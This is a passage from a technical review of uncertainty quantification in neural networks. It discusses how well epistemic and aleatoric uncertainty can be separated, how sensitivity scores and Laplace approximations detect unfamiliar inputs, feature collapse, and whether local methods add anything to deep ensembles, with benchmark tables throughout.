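Mucsányi and colleagues provide better evidence, with two scores whose rank correlation was only 0.15. They used an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty as the aleatoric score and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's hidden activations lie from those typical of the nearest class, as the epistemic score. The distance was also unrelated to annotator disagreement. So two useful scores need not be strongly correlated on ImageNet.

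However, the distance detector was trained on corrupted images of the same severity as those in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruption became one level stronger. The detector measures how unusual an image is, not whether plausible networks disagree about it.

### Changing the data

The correlation between the two estimates is arguably the wrong thing to measure because, as de Jong and colleagues point out, two accurate estimates have to be correlated if scarce data and noisy labels tend to occur together. They instead changed one cause at a time, training networks on between 1% and 100% of the data and, separately, giving between 0% and 100% of the examples random labels. In both cases they correlated the average uncertainty estimates with the error rate. The epistemic estimate should rise with errors caused by scarce data but not with those caused by label noise.

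The table gives mutual information results for networks trained from scratch and for pretrained networks. For ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues report the absolute values of the correlations that should be zero.

| Estimate | What changes | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Amount of data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
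| Epistemic | Label noise | 0 | 0.31 | over 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Aleatoric | Label noise | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Aleatoric | Amount of data | 0 | −0.90 | over 0.9 | 0.95 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate comes close to both ideals. This result is the best evidence so far that mutual information can pass the test on a large dataset, though it comes from a deep ensemble, not a local method. A correlation of 0.02 doesn't prove that the estimate stayed constant, because a rise followed by a fall can also produce it. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate did drop when all labels were random. The test also averages over a whole test set, and de Jong and colleagues accept that a score can behave well on average without separating the two kinds of uncertainty for individual inputs.

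The pretrained result matters more for sensitivity scores, since people mostly apply them to pretrained networks. In that experiment, all three ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights. The ensemble's epistemic estimates were very small, and the epistemic and aleatoric estimates each changed with both causes of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also have affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a pretrained network. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch.

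For local methods, Mucsányi and colleagues ran a smaller version of the data test themselves. They trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and averaged each estimate over the test images:

| Method | Epistemic, 10% of data | Epistemic, 100% | Aleatoric, 10% of data | Aleatoric, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.272 | 0.107 |
| Dropout | 0.103 | 0.037 | 0.209 | 0.055 |
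| SWAG | 0.285 | 0.033 | 0.418 | 0.056 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.161 | 0.037 | 0.235 | 0.084 |

All four epistemic estimates fall as the training set grows, as they should, although SWAG's first rises to 0.348 at half the data. But the aleatoric estimates fall too, and they should not, because a larger training set does not make the photographs any clearer. For the Laplace approximation, both estimates drop to 39% of their starting value. A network trained on few examples often gives middling probabilities because it has had too little data, and the formula counts this as noise in the data.

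De Jong and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where the aleatoric estimate rose with more data. The training schedule may explain the difference. They trained for more epochs on the smaller sets, which tends to make a network overconfident and so lowers its entropy. Either way, the aleatoric estimate depends on how much the network has learned for every method in the table.

### Is sensitivity at fault?

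Defenders of these scores can argue that the mixing comes from the formulas and the posteriors, not from sensitivity itself. The calculation with one logit per input supports them, since the same formula separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty only when Var(z) is right.

Regression allows a direct check, because researchers can construct tasks for which they know the correct posterior. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on 312 such tasks. The researchers took inputs from 13 real tabular datasets and generated targets from known distributions over functions, with known noise. The tasks varied in the family of functions, the noise and the coverage of the training data.

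The true posterior variance and the true noise turned out to have an average rank correlation of 0.42. The two-weight model leads one to expect something like this, since noisy regions teach a learner less. Measured against that figure, most methods look much better than before:

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the true 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 |
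| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 |
| NGBoost-NIG (decision trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 |

Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least when posterior variance is the target. When they used a broader target that includes the error of the actual prediction, the Laplace approximation's excess was +0.20.

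However, an estimate can have the right amount of correlation and still be inaccurate. The methods with the least excess correlation were not the most accurate. Across the methods, the rank correlation between the epistemic estimate and the broader target ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

One of their experiments does point to a fixable fault in the posterior. A last-layer Laplace approximation cannot detect differences between inputs that the earlier layers have erased. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and in these networks it helped to preserve distances between inputs. It raised the correlation with the broader target by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features, including the Laplace approximation, but made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

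The reply does not apply to scores based on isotropic noise or single-gradient norms, because they have no posterior to improve. More data can lower these scores only indirectly, by making the trained network more confident or changing its features.

### Reports of successful separation

Several recent papers report separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and the strength of each claim depends on what the paper held constant. *HybridFlow* (2025) relies on a low correlation between its two estimates on three regression datasets, much as Liu and colleagues relied on a correlation of 0.58 between their entropies from noise and from temperature. Low correlation is weak evidence, because replacing one of the estimates with random numbers would also produce it. If the true correlation on the three regression datasets is near the 0.42 of the artificial ones, a value near zero would be wrong.

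Varying the noise is a more informative control. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian neural network with built-in heat equations to predict how an electrical transformer's insulation ages. Adding measurement noise of 2%, 4% and 6% raised the aleatoric estimate, while the epistemic estimate stayed comparatively stable.

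It isn't clear that the estimate should be stable here. Going from 2% to 6% multiplies the variance of the added noise by nine. In the two-weight model with 100 examples, a ninefold rise in noise variance also raises the epistemic variance at the familiar input almost ninefold. A stable estimate would be correct if the heat equations supply most of the information, but an estimate that barely responds to the data would also be stable. Varying the number of measurements could distinguish these cases. Ramirez and colleagues varied the number of boundary measurements, but they report the effect on overall forecast quality, not on the epistemic estimate. Their data also come from one transformer over four days.

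Other work tests whether the two estimates are useful for different things. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies networks that first predict named concepts and then use these to predict the label. It replaces some predicted concepts with the true ones, choosing them by highest epistemic uncertainty, by highest aleatoric uncertainty or at random. Correcting the concepts chosen by the epistemic score had a different effect from correcting those chosen by the aleatoric score. This is good evidence that the scores differ, but it doesn't establish that one measures epistemic uncertainty and the other aleatoric. The paper also reports that its epistemic score tracks errors, but a score for total uncertainty would also do that.

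*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) measures entanglement by checking whether the score that theory recommends for a task performs better on it than the alternative. This assumes that the theory matches scores to tasks correctly. The results of Paplhám and colleagues give reason to doubt this assumption for out-of-distribution detection and active learning.

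*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) provides the most relevant control. It reports that its epistemic estimates respond more to the availability of data and that its aleatoric estimates follow disagreement in the labels. The method uses separate weights for each kind of uncertainty, and trains the epistemic estimate on reducible prediction error and the aleatoric estimate on label ambiguity. Its success on five benchmarks is evidence that a network can learn the distinction from data that record the ambiguity. An ordinary classifier trained with one label per image never receives that information, and perturbing the classifier after training does not supply it.

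### Questions that more data would not settle

Some researchers think the two categories are themselves faulty, so better estimates would not end the dispute. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the two-way view too simple for machine learning and proposes starting from the decision that a prediction has to support. Young proves that no classification can make epistemic uncertainty both equal to the mutual information and certain to vanish with more training data. The proof uses a case in which all further examples come from the wrong setting. Such cases also limit the test, because a score that stays high as data accumulate may be correct if the new data are irrelevant to the input.

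*Position* argues that the division breaks down altogether for language-model agents, which can ask questions. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, so even a model that knows every release date can't be sure which one the user wants. This uncertainty is aleatoric in that no amount of training would remove it given only the words so far, but epistemic in that a single follow-up question would. Such cases are common. By one count the paper cites, 56% of the test questions in a collection of real search queries are ambiguous in a similar way.

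The paper draws on an older engineering argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. An uncertainty would then be epistemic as long as the agent is willing to keep investigating it, and aleatoric once the agent stops.

Disturbing the weights would probably give the film question a low score, because all plausible versions of a well-informed model would divide their answers among the same few dates. A low score is correct if it is meant to show whether more training would help, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to ask the user something. *Position* itself accepts that the distinction remains useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label next, and asks researchers who use the terms to say exactly what they mean by them and what the estimate is for.

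## Do sensitivity scores work on unfamiliar inputs?

Sensitivity scores can flag inputs unlike the training data only if small disturbances easily change the predictions on those inputs. In ordinary networks, these predictions are sometimes extremely stable. When the logits are very large, a disturbance barely changes the softmax output. A network can also give an unfamiliar input the same hidden features as a familiar one.

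### Saturation far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of some class when an input is moved far enough in almost any direction. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If we multiply an input by a growing number δ, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits change linearly with δ, so the gap between the largest and the others grows without limit and the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. This holds as long as no two classes have identical slopes in that region.

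The smallest example is a two-class model with one weight, w = 1, and the logit z = wδ, where δ is also the input. If the posterior variance of w is 1, the variance of z is δ². The table shows how several quantities change as δ grows.

| Quantity | δ = 1 | δ = 5 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| Weight-noise score, p(1 − p)δ² | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Input-noise score, p(1 − p)w² | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
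| Variance of the logit | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| Confidence after the probit correction | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Both noise scores rank the farthest input as the most familiar. But the variance of the logit keeps growing with distance, so the signal of epistemic uncertainty is still present before the softmax.

Sampling and differentiating can also give very different scores here. At δ = 10, the small-disturbance formula for mutual information, ½p(1 − p)Var(z), gives 0.002, while draws from this posterior give about 0.36. The sampled value is much higher because roughly one draw in six makes w negative and so predicts the other class, usually with great confidence. Such a disturbance is far too large for the formula to hold.

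Hein and colleagues point out that dividing the logits by a temperature can't remove the problem, because the logits still grow without limit. They also note that the theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. The theorem alone therefore can't explain why scores can fail badly on real images, as weight noise did with the CIFAR-100 network.

### What the last-layer Laplace approximation guarantees

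The table's last row comes from Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Averaging a two-class prediction over a Gaussian logit with mean z and variance v has no exact formula, but the probit approximation is close. It replaces the logit with

z / √(1 + πv/8)

With z = δ and v = δ², this approaches √(8/π), or about 1.60, as δ grows. The confidence therefore approaches 0.83, not 1. Uncertainty in the last layer's weights is enough for this, because the last hidden vector h grows with δ and the standard deviation of the logit grows at the same rate. If μ is the vector of last-layer weights and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance, the limiting confidence is at most

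sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ_min/8))

where the sigmoid is the two-class version of the softmax.

This ceiling can be very high. It is 0.9997 when ‖μ‖ is 5 and λ_min is 1. More training data shrinks the covariance of a Laplace approximation, which moves the ceiling closer to 1. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that familiar inputs get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. In the table, corrected confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.83, so if the training data lie around δ = 1, ranking by confidence still puts unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

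In the experiments, unfamiliar inputs usually scored as more uncertain than familiar ones. For two-class problems, Kristiadi and colleagues tried to distinguish images of random noise, multiplied by 100, from familiar images. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 on four datasets with the last-layer approximation, and at most 0.51 without it. But they chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain it made the network on random noise, which favours the method in this test. The approximation also lowered average confidence on familiar digits from 99.9% to 79.4%, without changing any predicted label.

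The theorem doesn't cover networks with more than two classes. In tests on four such networks, the last-layer approximation detected noise multiplied by 2,000 almost perfectly for three. For the fourth, which was trained on digits, average confidence on the noise was 99.9% and the AUROC was only 0.10. A Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers raised that network's AUROC to 0.97. The last-layer approximation made less difference on ordinary images from other datasets. For a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 on scenes.

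Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig address the high ceiling on confidence in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). The logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate because the variance is quadratic in the distance from the data. They add a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose variance grows with the cube of that distance. In the one-weight example, a variance of δ³ would give a corrected confidence of 0.62 at δ = 10 and 0.54 at δ = 100, approaching an even split. The extension can be added to a trained network without changing its predictions near the data.

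### Feature collapse

A correction based on h works only if h differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A network learns to keep the information that separates its training classes and may discard the rest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily, a problem known as feature collapse. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from those features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

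The network f = a·relu(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with weights (a, b₁, b₂) = (1, 1, 0) and the single training input (1, 0), produces the hidden value 1 at both (1, 0) and the new input (1, 1). With α = 1, the last-layer Laplace variance is therefore 0.5 at both. A Laplace approximation over all three weights gives a variance of 0.67 at the training input and 1.67 at the new one, because the gradient with respect to b₂ depends directly on x₂. So a score that uses the earlier layers can still distinguish inputs that collapse to the same hidden value.

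Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information the last hidden layer loses. They trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector couldn't train on the unfamiliar ones, and tested it on new images from the same sources. For ImageNet and a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, its error was still over 5%, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

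### Keeping the features sensitive

The usual remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the requirement as

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h₁, h₂) ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

for every pair of inputs, where d is a distance and h₁ and h₂ are the features of x₁ and x₂. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from having huge effects.

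Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This limits how much a layer can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them, so a layer could still map every input to the same point. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can limit the shrinking. If a block computes x + g(x), and g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, then the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. With c = 0.5, ten such blocks are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth of the original distance. This guarantee is very weak for a deep network, although distances may typically be preserved much better.

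SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, combines such features with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, so that the variance rises with distance from the training features. DDU, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and treats a low density at h as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. DDU doesn't perturb the network or its inputs, but like the last-layer Laplace variance, it measures how unusual h is, so both depend on the same features. The table gives AUROCs from tests by Mukhoti and colleagues.

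| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.815 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.831 |
| Entropy of five-network ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.830 |

DDU performs about as well as the ensemble with a single network. SNGP is less consistent, and does worse than plain entropy in the last column. The comparison doesn't show how much spectral normalisation contributes, because DDU also uses a different score from the plain classifier. In another test, Mukhoti and colleagues found that unfamiliar images had clearly lower densities than familiar ones in a normalised residual network, but not in two older networks. The older networks lacked residual connections as well as normalisation, so the architecture could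 explain the result.

Studies that test the components separately attribute less of the benefit to normalisation. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. It found that the two-sided constraint can help detection on simple tasks but makes no significant difference on more complex ones. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trained a small network of fixed design on five CIFAR-10 classes. Adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection raised the AUROC of a mutual-information score on house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628. The improvement on the other five CIFAR-10 classes was modest, and a score that doesn't use labels still tended to rank the house numbers as more familiar than the training classes.

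Too much smoothness may even cause the features to collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) argues that a small upper bound K_U concentrates them around their mean. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) raises another difficulty, the choice of the input distance d for high-dimensional data. Moving a photograph a few pixels to one side can change its pixel values a lot, while photographs of a cat and a dog may differ little by the same measure. Preserving pixel distances therefore doesn't guarantee that the features keep the differences that matter.

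The best recent evidence for SNGP comes from tabular data rather than images. Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods with a known posterior, and SNGP was one of the two that came closest to the true uncertainty. One of their three families of target functions was drawn from Gaussian processes, which may have favoured SNGP. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but notes that it doesn't capture differences between separately trained solutions.

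### Replacing the curvature with the identity

Even with good features, we still have to choose a covariance. In *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2023) removed the curvature from the last-layer Laplace approximation. They replaced the usual covariance, (F + λI)⁻¹, with (λI)⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which equals the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix for standard classification losses. The training data then affect the covariance only through λ, which they choose by marginal likelihood.

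The table gives AUROCs for near and far foreign images. The empirical Fisher matrix is a version of F computed from the true labels.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.817 / 0.889 |
| Laplace, empirical Fisher | 0.895 / 0.921 | 0.817 / 0.802 | 0.819 / 0.895 |
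| Laplace, identity | 0.900 / 0.925 | 0.815 / 0.808 | 0.819 / 0.895 |

The identity matrix did slightly better than the empirical Fisher matrix on CIFAR-10, and the two practically tied on ImageNet-200. Plain softmax confidence beat every Laplace version on ImageNet-200. On the two CIFAR datasets, the Kronecker-factored version did no better than softmax confidence, as one would expect if 50,000 training images had made its covariance too narrow to affect the predictions.

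These results count against the idea that the curvature of the training loss carries most of the signal for detection, at least in the last layer. The identity version gives every logit the same variance, ‖h‖²/λ, so the probit correction divides all the logits by

√(1 + π‖h‖²/(8λ))

With the λ of 2.76 that Zhdanov and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, this is 2.1 for a feature vector of length 5 and 3.9 for one of length 10. So the method is a temperature that depends on the length of the feature vector, much like the normalisation that accounted for most of Fold's gain on CIFAR-10. This doesn't affect Park and colleagues' finding that curvature is higher on unfamiliar images, because they measured curvature at each test input.

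A method can also become better at detecting unfamiliar inputs without having a better posterior. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. The Gaussians fit the familiar images less and less well, but detection of unfamiliar ones improved at every step.

Curvature can help when classes are hard to separate. Zhdanov and colleagues trained networks on five easily separated CIFAR-100 classes, including flowers and insects, and then replaced these one at a time with tree species. As the classes became harder to separate, the Fisher version overtook the identity. They suggest that with well-separated classes, a few very large eigenvalues dominate the Fisher matrix, which then describes the features poorly. Results on CIFAR-10 partly supported this explanation, as training for flatness reduced the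 identity's lead from 0.4 percentage points to 0.1 on far images but hardly changed it on near ones. Training for flatness also raised the AUROC of the standard approximation to 0.919 on near images and 0.939 on far ones, a larger gain than any choice of matrix had produced.

### Disturbing the training instead of the trained network

*TULiP* tries to recover information about the training data without storing any. It treats training as approximately linear, so that the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights stay fixed while the weights move. For a small hypothetical change to the network during training, it proves that the effect left over at a test input when training ends is at most

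C × (distance from its gradient to the nearest training gradient) + a constant

If an input's gradient resembles that of some training example, the model's prediction for that input can't change much. The factor C in the bound grows exponentially with the remaining training time, so the bound is useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty but not for estimating how large the uncertainty is.

Computing that distance would require the training set, so the method replaces it with two quantities it can estimate from the network alone. The first is the squared length of the gradient, estimated by adding random noise to the weights. The second is how strongly the output depends on what training changed, measured by running the network once more with its weights moved along the path from their average starting point to their final values. The score is the first quantity plus a constant, minus a multiple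 of the second. The method then rescales the predictions of ten noisy copies of the network so that their variance equals the score, averages their probabilities and takes the entropy of the result.

The subtracted term matters most. Without it, the score on ImageNet was the squared length of the logit gradient, which was only slightly larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Subtracting this term raised the AUROC of the variance alone by over 15 points on far images. The table gives AUROCs for the full method.

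| Familiar images | Entropy, near / far | TULiP, near / far | Best other method, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 / 0.908 | 0.894 / 0.923 | 0.887 / 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 / 0.781 | 0.808 / 0.788 | 0.813 / 0.817 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.836 / 0.905 | 0.838 / 0.911 | 0.837 / 0.939 |
| ImageNet | 0.766 / 0.862 | 0.784 / 0.889 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

TULiP improves on plain entropy everywhere, but by less than one point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. It has the best result for near images on three of the four datasets. The paper claims that TULiP is in the top two on all four, but it ranks fourth on CIFAR-100 in the paper's own results. Other methods do much better on far images.

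TULiP's main advantage is consistency. ASH, which removes many activations in a late layer, was the best method on far ImageNet images. With newer weights for the same architecture, ASH fell to 0.360 on near images and 0.299 on far ones, while TULiP scored 0.668 and 0.744. The largest logit, which needs no disturbance, did a little better than TULiP with these weights. TULiP also needs some familiar images to set its constants.

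### Is detection a test of epistemic uncertainty?

All these comparisons assume that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should detect unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that is high for a previously unseen input and falls once that input is added to the training set. A reviewer of *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) asked why the title referred to better epistemic uncertainty when the results concerned detection. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues replied that epistemic uncertainty should be high on unfamiliar images, so detection is a reasonable way to validate it. They consider active learning a second step, because it also requires the chosen examples to have little aleatoric uncertainty.

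Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its known labels applies, not where the input came from. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a picture of an aeroplane has no correct label, and the network may confidently choose one because the aeroplane shares some feature with cats or dogs. They found that several scores based on the logits of ImageNet networks were close to chance at detecting pictures of striped textures. High uncertainty can also be appropriate for familiar images. ImageNet photographs containing several objects had high uncertainty, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

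Their most general argument is that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior would shrink to a point and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They illustrated this by fitting a last-layer Laplace approximation to growing numbers of pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the data grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached the plain classifier's performance.

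The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight. That assumption fails in the two-weight model with all its examples at (1, 0), where the variance at (0, 1) stays at 10 no matter how many examples are added. Familiar data can much more easily determine every weight in a last layer, because the training features usually vary at least a little in every direction. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on last-layer approximations for detection, but weaker evidence against epistemic uncertainty in general.

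An uncertainty score can be correct even when it fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a different collection of sentence pairs, SNLI. With the threshold on uncertainty scores set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, more than 95% of the new pairs also passed. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so low uncertainty may be justified if the model has learned the task. Similarly, in Grünefeld and colleagues' linear classifier, all plausible boundaries give a remote input the same label.

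Wizgall and colleagues accept detection of unfamiliar inputs as a test when detection is the purpose. They worry that, without a known true value to compare scores with, researchers gradually come to treat the test as the definition of epistemic uncertainty. The case for using detection as a test is strongest when plausible networks would disagree on the unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can check this by training several networks, but few detection benchmarks do so.

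The choice of test also matters in practice, because training a network to be uncertain about foreign images can improve its results on one test and worsen them on another. Li and colleagues trained a network to give even probabilities across classes on a large collection of outliers. It got better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. A hospital that receives scans from a new machine, for example, may prefer correct diagnoses to a warning that the scans are unfamiliar.

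## What does probing one trained network miss?

A sensitivity score covers only weights close to the trained ones, so it can miss distant weights that fit the data just as well but give a different answer.

If the one-weight model f = sin(wx) fits 100 training examples at x = 1 and 100 at x = 2 with w = 1, it fits them equally well with w = 1 + 2π, because the larger weight adds a multiple of 2π to wx at both inputs. At x = 0.5 it adds only π, which changes the prediction from 0.48 to −0.48. With a noise variance of 1 and a wide prior, the Laplace approximation around w = 1 gives the prediction at x = 0.5 a standard deviation of only 0.04. More examples at x = 1 and x = 2 would shrink this standard deviation further without ruling out the second solution.

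The weights between the two solutions fit badly. Researchers call each region of well-fitting weights a basin, and a local score explores only one.

### Basins in real networks

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared variation around one trained image classifier with variation between separately trained ones. They measured disagreement as the share of test images that two networks labeled differently, adjusted for accuracy because weak networks differ more by chance. They varied a trained network by moving its weights in random directions, applying dropout, and sampling from two Gaussians fitted to weights from the training run. The predictions stayed close to the original network's. Networks that started from different random weights reached similar accuracy but disagreed much more. This gap was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks.

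Distance between weights exaggerates the separation, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed their weights in random proportions. The mixtures were on average 72 percentage points less accurate than the networks, so the networks lay in different basins. Reordering the hidden units to match across networks reduced this accuracy gap from 72 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but only from 68 to 41 on CIFAR-100.

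Lion and colleagues also built ensembles that stay in one basin, by training one network for a while and then continuing from that point several times with the examples in different orders. On CIFAR-10 these reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for ordinary ensembles. On CIFAR-100 they reached 75.9%, compared with 78.2% for ordinary ensembles and 73.4% for a single network. Much of the gap with ordinary ensembles closed when the single-basin networks were trained to imitate networks from other basins. One basin therefore contains more variety than a search inside it easily finds, and adding noise to finished weights is a weaker search than continued training.

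Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how quickly shared training removes this variety. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, and branched several runs off a partly trained model. By their fitted formula, runs that separate halfway through training keep about 37% of the disagreement between independent runs, and runs that separate with a tenth of the training left keep about 18%. Runs that trained only LoRA adapters disagreed two to four times less than runs that updated all the weights from the same starting point, so Bayesian methods that treat only an adapter as uncertain may underestimate uncertainty.

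Local scores can still identify the inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, since missing training data affect every basin. Madras and colleagues found that their score tracked the spread of predictions across retrained networks on small tabular datasets.

### Adding local uncertainty to an ensemble

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The ensemble predicts the average of their probabilities, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is usually the mutual information (the entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the members' predictions). If two networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the mutual information is 0.673 − 0.468 = 0.205.

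Because all the members are trained on the same data, this estimate leaves out how much the networks would change with a different sample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the effect of the data sample from that of randomness in training by comparing ensembles with networks trained on resampled data. In its experiments, randomness in training appeared to have the larger effect, which would explain why ensembles work well despite leaving out the other.

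If ensembles capture differences between basins and local methods capture uncertainty within one, combining them should help. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SST-2 (sentences labelled positive or negative) and QM9 (molecular energies). They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They then placed a Gaussian around each member, using SWAG or the last-layer Laplace approximation, and averaged the predictions over 200 draws. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on familiar test data, where lower is better. The CIFAR-10 results are for the smaller of two architectures.

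| Dataset | Members | Plain | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.180 | 0.208 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.412 |
| SST-2 | 5 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.393 |
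| SST-2 | 20 | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.388 |

SWAG clearly helps a single network, but its advantage almost disappears in ensembles of five. With 20 members, no local method in the table beats the plain ensemble. On QM9, SWAG ensembles of 20 did slightly better than plain ones, but ensembles that used only the centres of SWAG's Gaussians did better still. The gain therefore came from averaging weights over training, and the spread around the average reduced it.

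Accuracy barely changed in most cases, and the main harm was to calibration. On CIFAR-100, SWAG reduced a single network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.6 percentage points to 2.0. But with 20 members, the gap was 4.9 points for the plain ensemble, 7.9 with SWAG and 8.2 with the Laplace approximation. This is probably because averaging networks that disagree already lowers confidence, and Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each Gaussian for use on its own. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the ensembles in almost every case they tried. On CIFAR-10, SWAG ensembles with suitably shrunken Gaussians even beat plain ones, especially with five or ten members.

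The ensembles with local uncertainty kept a very small lead in AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even at 10 and 20 members. The best local method varied between datasets. A better posterior might add more, since the Laplace approximation here covered only the last layer.

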